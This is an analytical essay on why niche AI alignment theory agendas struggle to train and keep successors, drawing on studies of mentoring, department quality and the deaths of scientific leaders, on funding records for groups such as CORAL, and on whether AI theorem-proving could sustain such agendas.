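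*When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017) is a reply on behalf of Software and Data Carpentry, which run two-day computing workshops. The 48 participants had attended an unknown number of different programmes. If ten went to one that taught writing and ten to one that taught statistics, a real benefit in each subject could disappear in the average. The PhD itself also teaches these skills, so students who missed the boot camp could catch up, which they couldn't do if the short course were the only one. Word added that organisers often choose a short format because there aren't enough experts to teach a longer one, and niche agendas have the same shortage.

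The study could also easily have missed a small benefit because it had few participants. By a rough calculation, groups of 48 and 246 give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The study was observational, so weaker students might have chosen to attend, although controlling for previous research experience didn't change the result. It is strong evidence against large, lasting benefits from typical boot camps, but weak evidence against modest benefits from a particularly good one.

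These studies may be most useful as a guide to judging programmes. Participants usually enjoy short courses and believe that they learned a lot. For example, *Building capacity for HIV and implementation science among students* reports that 90% of participants were "very satisfied" with a research training programme that included a six-week boot camp, and that their average rating in one subject rose from 2.56 to 4.13. Such figures can't show a lasting effect without a comparison group or a test some years later. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for trainee surgeons, found benefits for less than six months and uncertain effects after that. Word's survey of 530 people, 77% of whom felt more confident with the tools they had been taught, is weak evidence of skill for the same reason, although confidence may be valuable in itself.

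Some recent evidence suggests that longer programmes lead to more research. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact the Development of Professional Research Skills* compares a two-year programme with an accelerated one-year version. The two-year students had more publications and presentations, though they also had an extra year in which to publish. They had higher ratings of their research skills too, but were no more likely to enrol in graduate school. This fits MATS's decision to offer extensions, but it doesn't show that extra time makes someone more likely to stay in research.

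### Strong departments

The best natural experiment on supervision comes from Nazi persecution. In April 1933 the new German government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while many departments lost nobody.

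In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed all 690 people in the available records who earned a mathematics PhD at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Normally it is hard to tell whether good departments produce good mathematicians or merely attract them. But during this period the government removed professors for reasons unrelated to their students' ability, so Waldinger could compare how students' results changed at departments that lost strong professors with how they changed elsewhere.

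He measured the quality of a department by how often mathematicians later cited the papers its professors published from 1925 to 1932. The dismissed professors averaged four times as many citations a year as those who stayed. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in department quality.

| Outcome for PhD students | Average for all 690 | Effect of a better department |
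|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These are large effects for people who were already highly selected, and they are the strongest reason to think that successful mentors do more than choose successful students. Mathematics is also closer to agent foundations than laboratory biology is. But Waldinger measured the average quality of a department, so his figures don't isolate the effect of losing one's own supervisor. A niche agenda may offer students one founder on video calls, without the seminars, other potential advisers and fellow students that a department provides. His outcomes also don't show whether anyone continued a dismissed professor's line of research.

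In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect the productivity of established professors. His explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their own university. An experienced mathematician entering alignment has research skills but no network in the new field, so might benefit more from introductions than from basic training.

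### Mentors and their protégés

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, using records from 1960 to 2017. They put mentors into groups of six who matched on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year when one of them first won a scientific prize. They then looked at protégés who had graduated before the prize, on the theory that students of similar ability would have chosen all six mentors but only one mentor had the skills to produce prizewinning work.

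Protégés of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves. After statistical controls, they were about 2.1 times as likely to win prizes and 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. Some of the controls, such as how often other scientists cited the protégé, may depend on good mentoring, so these lower figures could be underestimates. They could also be overestimates, because matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. A future prizewinner may have been better at spotting talent, or may have been working on a more promising subject.

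The protégés' early records are some evidence against that worry. Both groups got first jobs at universities of similar rank. For about ten years the protégés of future prizewinners did worse, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37 for the others, but they later overtook them. If mentoring caused this pattern, judging mentors by what their students had done two years after training would have favoured the wrong ones. None of the niche agendas discussed here has had students for long enough to rule out late developers.

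The most important result for succession is that protégés were more successful when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors pass on tacit skills, such as how to choose a problem and present a result, which protégés can then use on something new. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure tacit knowledge. Another possibility is that the most able protégés had the most ideas of their own and would have left their mentors' topics anyway.

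Ordinary mentoring seems to have much smaller effects. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 mentoring studies in which having a mentor had a correlation of 0.19 with academic success, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between students. This does not necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues' figures, because the meta-analysis compared students with and without mentors, while Ma and colleagues compared exceptional mentors with very good ones. A founder who is good at research may still be only an average mentor.

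Later mentors may matter more than early ones. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine, and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than graduate supervisors did. This is encouraging for PIBBSS, which recruits experienced researchers.

Successors may also benefit from having more than one mentor. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, traced more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and measured success by how many PhD students each later supervised, which is unusually close to the requirement that a successor train others. Scientists who had several supervisors went on to supervise more students than those who had one. When the supervisors had very different expertise,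 their students were more likely to supervise many people, but also more likely to supervise nobody. A close colleague of the founder might therefore be a safer second mentor than someone from a distant field.

### The death of a leader

Few niche alignment agendas have lost their founder, but hundreds of subfields in biology have lost their leader. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It used the keywords and abstracts of their recent papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

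After a scientist died, papers in the subfield by their former coauthors fell 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose 8.6%. Coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers, so a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers lost about two from coauthors and gained about eight from others. Most of the growth came from scientists who had not been active in the subfield before.

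The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics but mostly did not build on the dead scientist's research. Their contributions were often important, and the number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own area. There was also some evidence that fewer outsiders entered where the remaining collaborators were close-knit.

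About half of the scientists died after a long illness and might have had time to choose and prepare successors. The main results were similar for sudden and expected deaths, so any preparation they made didn't prevent the change. That is discouraging for founders who hope their closest colleagues will carry on. But a fall in coauthors' papers doesn't show that those colleagues couldn't have continued. They may have lost a source of ideas or funding, or decided other problems were more interesting.

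The analogy is weakest for newcomers. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 academics in 2015, and many of them could have moved into a neighbouring subfield. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. If Kosoy stopped working on infra-Bayesianism, there would be no comparable pool of qualified outsiders, so newcomers might not make up for the loss among collaborators. Singular learning theory, which already attracts people from several fields, fits the analogy better.

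### Independence and continuity

Waldinger, Kaiser, and Ma and colleagues used very different methods, yet all found that prolonged contact with accomplished researchers made a difference. Findings differ on what happens to the research programme. Students did worse when their departments lost strong professors, whereas subfields attracted more influential work when they lost a star. These results conflict partly because they measure different people's success. Both can be true, because students need teachers and established outsiders need room for their own ideas.

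| Study | What it counted | Does continuing the mentor's programme count as success? |
|---|---|---|
| Feldon and colleagues | Research skills, publications and sense of belonging | No |
| Waldinger | Journal publication, professorships and citations | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Prizes, academy membership and citations | No, and protégés who stayed close to their mentors' topics did worse |
| Wuestman and colleagues | PhD students later supervised | No, students in any subject count |
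| Azoulay and colleagues | Papers in the leader's subfields | Partly, since work in the subfield counts even if it takes another approach |

None of these studies measured succession directly. Good mentors may therefore produce the kind of independent scientists these studies count as successes, and still have nobody to continue their own programmes. Hubinger and Garrabrant, who attended MIRI's events and then started new agendas, would count as successes in almost any of the studies.

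Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 highly productive academics, who overwhelmingly named protégés with careers nearly identical to their own as their most successful. A founder with the same preference might encourage the students most likely to stay, even if others would do more original work. That could be reasonable when an agenda has only two or three people and would otherwise disappear.

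The negative result for protégés who stay close to their mentors may also arise partly because prize committees and citation counts tend to favor new directions. These measures may therefore undervalue a successor for the same reason that van den Besselaar and Sandström's independence score does.

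## Why do trained people not carry an agenda on?

Someone who has learned a niche agenda may still drop it because nobody will pay for the work, another job is better, the agenda no longer seems promising, or rapid AI progress makes slow theory look pointless. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who left these agendas. Of these reasons, lack of funding and positions has the best evidence. Doubt about the agenda explains the clearest individual case, and the evidence for the other two is mostly indirect.

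### Money and posts

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she planned to put considerable effort into recruiting more researchers. Her laboratory, CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory), later appealed on Manifund for money to hire a third researcher. Kosoy described a team of two, herself and Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money had come from ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and a donor lottery. The appeal is undated, but it had failed by March 2026.

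Kosoy foresaw three risks: she might not find a suitable person, she might hire someone without enough skill, or the research direction might turn out badly. She did not list the risk that nobody would donate. Even if the appeal had succeeded, the money would have lasted about a year, which is not long for someone who must first learn the theory.

There is no public sign that CORAL has hired anyone since. As of May 2026, Kosoy's list of LessWrong posts included five attempts to recruit people, the earliest from March 2022. All five had closed, and she had not announced a new colleague in any of the posts. She offered to mentor PIBBSS fellows that summer, and told applicants that exceptional ones might get a paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards if it had the funds.

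Some people Kosoy trained stayed for a time. By October 2023, one of her MATS scholars from the winter 2022 cohort held a long-term position working on the agenda. A mathematician who had worked with her for two years taught an online course in learning theory, meant as a first step towards infra-Bayesianism. But when Kosoy wrote the appeal, the team was only her and Appel, so these people had either left or were working outside CORAL.

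Lack of funding also led Kosoy to cancel a training programme. She had proposed it in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), planning to take two to four people for three months, with a stipend, weekly calls and a two-week workshop. She also reported that interest had been modest. When she asked what had put people off, the only person who answered was waiting until after a learning theory course to decide. Vinayak Pathak asked to see the list of projects before applying, and is presumably the Pathak who published a paper with Kosoy the following year. If so, at least one interested person became a contributor even though the programme never ran.

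Other theorists have raised more than CORAL. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million of recommended grants, including these:

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | $140,000 | None |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | None |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | None |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 |
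| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | None |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |

CORAL's share was 0.4% of the total and would cover about four months at its earlier rate of spending. Wentworth and Lorell together got $488,000, so a general dislike of theory can't explain the difference. The fund did not publish the amounts requested, so CORAL may have asked for less.

CORAL's income may have fallen since. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Kosoy's project as closed, along with six of the 21 others in the same part of the programme. This probably means only that the grants ended as planned, but CORAL would still have to replace the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce its next main round of recommendations in September 2026, and it is unclear whether CORAL received anything.

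Someone without an employer may find it even harder. One person asked donors on Manifund to fund their living costs so they could build on Kosoy's work, and received no bids. The project sought a better measure of how simple a hypothesis is. The standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates the hypothesis, and no algorithm can compute it in general. The question was sensible, but the applicant listed no publications, so donors would have needed to know the subject well to judge the proposal.

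MATS found similar obstacles among its scholars as a whole. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24 about the obstacles to a successful alignment career. Over the programme, lacking a mentor, collaborators or experience with a specific agenda became less of an obstacle, while funding became more of one. At the end, more than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle. Mentors thought 77% of the scholars they assessed could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. Many scholars therefore probably lacked a publication record more than ability.

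A niche agenda can make this worse because hiring committees may give little weight to forum posts. Infra-Bayesianism has improved in this respect. Kosoy announced three papers between May 2024 and June 2025, and a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper by Aryal and colleagues.

Some people will accept low pay for a few months. Rocket and colleagues report that 35% of the MATS alumni surveyed would have attended the programme without pay. Living on one short grant after another is harder, and one alumnus who tried it found it too stressful to continue. Another alumnus took a postdoctoral job in a different subject and thought about alignment in the evenings and at weekends.

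The theory posts available in 2026 were often short as well. Dovetail's lasted ten weeks, with an extension only if it had the money, and were open only to UK residents. Principia, which studies the theory of how neural networks learn, offered six months. PrincInt and the Fields Institute in Toronto had two-year postdocs in mathematics for AI safety, but these were about interpreting neural networks, not agent foundations.

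Universities can offer several years of support, as Melbourne did for Murfet's students. Kosoy is a PhD student at the Technion in Israel, and her doctoral research is the same as her research at CORAL. That gives the agenda a place in a university, but a PhD student can't normally supervise other PhD students.

### Better offers

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 replies, mostly from its more engaged and successful alumni. The results count people at a "frontier lab", which usually means a company that builds the most advanced AI models. However, in one group 94% were at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so the categories overlap. MATS didn't publish definitions that would separate them, and the figures therefore don't show how many alumni went to large AI companies.

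In their replies, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A strong résumé and a good reference are at least as useful for getting a job at an AI company as for continuing the mentor's agenda.

Of the 20 respondents from the fourth and fifth cohorts, 18 had received funding after the programme, compared with 16 of the 63 from the seventh and eighth. More of the recent alumni may have taken salaried jobs and needed no grant, but they had also had less time to apply, and MATS counted a missing answer as a "no".

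Fellows also see a lot of experimental work during the programme. In winter 2023–24, 52% of MATS presentations were about interpretability, and Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce that share. A theorist who has spent three months learning definitions may well envy people who already have results.

AI companies also compete for people who have never taken part in an alignment programme. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a LessWrong post by an academic mathematician, reports that senior researchers are leaving for leading AI companies and that some have never thought about the risk of catastrophe. In the discussion, the mathematician adds that Jacob Tsimerman left to work on safety at OpenAI after winning the Fields Medal. Kosoy needs people who can prove difficult original theorems, and these companies can now hire some of the best.

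However, the individual cases don't suggest that large AI companies have taken many people from the niche agendas. Larsen left Wentworth's stream and eventually went into policy, and Corlouer moved from singular learning theory to studying lying in language models. Neither is known to have left for a large AI company. They may have found the new work more useful or more interesting, and a founder with more money might not have kept them.

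### Doubt about the agenda

Matolcsi is the clearest case of someone who studied an agenda closely and left because he was not persuaded. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a commenter raised similar doubts and thought that many problems in agent foundations were either too hard or badly defined. Some require theorems about arbitrary computer programs, which are so varied that mathematicians can prove very little about them in general. Others concern things that don't exist, such as what would happen if an agent took an action that, as a matter of mathematical fact, its own program never takes. An agent may need to consider such impossible cases, but before anyone can prove a theorem about them, somebody has to argue philosophically for what properties they should have.

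A working mathematician agreed with this. But others in the discussion recommended ARC or Kosoy's agenda to mathematicians who wanted to help, so people who know the field are divided.

When able people study an agenda and then leave, the field may be working properly. Many research programmes fail in every science, and alignment has so few theorists that anyone who keeps a weak agenda alive is a loss to a stronger one. In her 2025 proposal, Kosoy called her agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem. She may be right, but founders tend to believe in their own agendas, while a student has invested less and can judge more freely. On this view, a fellowship that ends in a well-argued rejection of the agenda is still useful to its funder.

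The counterargument is that too few people may ever have judged the agenda competently. Suppose each competent judge is right about an agenda 70% of the time. If three judges decide independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time, and if fifteen do, 95%. By Kosoy's reported estimate, three people had fully understood the original infra-Bayesian sequence, and two of them presumably wrote it. People who read Matolcsi's review before trying the mathematics aren't independent judges either, because they start with his conclusions.

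Funders have much the same problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders assessed projects in subjects from biosecurity to journalism, and the resulting list has more than 80 entries. Most of the recommenders probably had no time to work through a proof. The size of a grant is therefore weak evidence of how good an agenda is.

An agenda that stops can sometimes be revived. Watanabe published his first book on singular learning theory 14 years before Murfet outlined an alignment programme based on it, and Riechers encountered computational mechanics nearly 20 years before Simplex applied it to transformers. Both theories had a substantial literature and living experts when alignment researchers became interested. A founder who can't find a successor might do better to finish a good textbook than to run another recruitment round, since the textbook would at least let someone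 restart the work later.

### Do people expect AI to get there first?

Some people have given up on theory because they think there is too little time. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalled that MIRI once tried to divide alignment into attractive mathematical problems, then mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. Another guessed that even three times the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution, and suggested that mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence instead. A third wanted mathematicians to work both on increasing human intelligence and on preventing anyone from building superintelligence soon.

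These comments are about strategy and don't explain why any particular fellow left an agenda. They also combine two beliefs, that powerful AI will come soon and that the available theories are poor. Someone who held only the first might work on theory more urgently.

People are still joining these agendas. Duleba (2026), who has a background in software engineering, began full-time alignment work on 1 January 2026 by studying natural abstractions with Wentworth. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations give him about a week of material to work through. The SPAR participants also chose infra-Bayesianism while AI was advancing very quickly. It is too early to say how many of them will stay.

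### Could AI systems carry an agenda on?

AI systems now prove important theorems so often that *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes it as daily news. A commenter there expected people to still be talking about these discoveries in a hundred years. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), compared good open problems to a non-renewable resource that could become scarce.

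Models this capable could probably do much of what newcomers have done for niche agendas. Appel began by filling out Kosoy's proof sketches, and Mayer answered a precise question that Garrabrant had left open. Models can help with exposition too. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician announced more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, organised into eight agendas. Claude and GPT had generated the problems while he was writing a survey.

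It is less clear how much expertise the person using the model needs. The post describes amateurs who ask for a career-making theorem and get one. A commenter replied that the biggest results so far had come from strong professionals who knew which theorems to ask for. If the commenter is right, AI makes a founder more productive, but an agenda that loses its founder still needs someone who understands it.

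Proving theorems is also only part of a founder's work. A successor would constantly have to make decisions such as which theorem to try to prove, and these can't be checked the way a computer can check a formal proof.

Models may find such decisions harder than proofs. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought the best AI tools felt superhuman but still lacked a "spark of genius", and that there were too many possible approaches to search without a clever perspective. This is only one user's impression, and better models could soon make it outdated.

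Some researchers are working on this weakness directly. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes a stream in which fellows build datasets and test training methods to improve models' reasoning about theoretical alignment and decision theory. Someone with a talent for theory may therefore leave theory to train a model to do it.

AI may also make human successors harder to train. In the passage Willison quotes, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project matures. He feared that people would stop sharing promising directions. A niche founder might welcome the attention, but a list of open problems has been an easy way to find people worth mentoring, as Garrabrant's list was with Mayer. If a model can solve the whole list in a week, the founder gets the theorems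 but learns very little about the person who submits them.

The agenda would still need a human successor to decide what the theorems should be about. Proof-checking software can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people want. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a correct proof can describe an agent that sees nothing bad in torture, although a good AI model might have detected that problem too.

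The harder problem is trust, because these theories are meant to help people decide when an AI system is safe. If no person understands a theory, people have to rely on another AI system's judgment. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematicians produce "human understanding". Pure mathematicians can debate that, but an alignment theory that nobody understands would be of little use for deciding whether a system is safe. If capable models can do the proofs, one or two people might be enough to keep an agenda going, so paying their salaries for several years may matter more than recruiting a large group.
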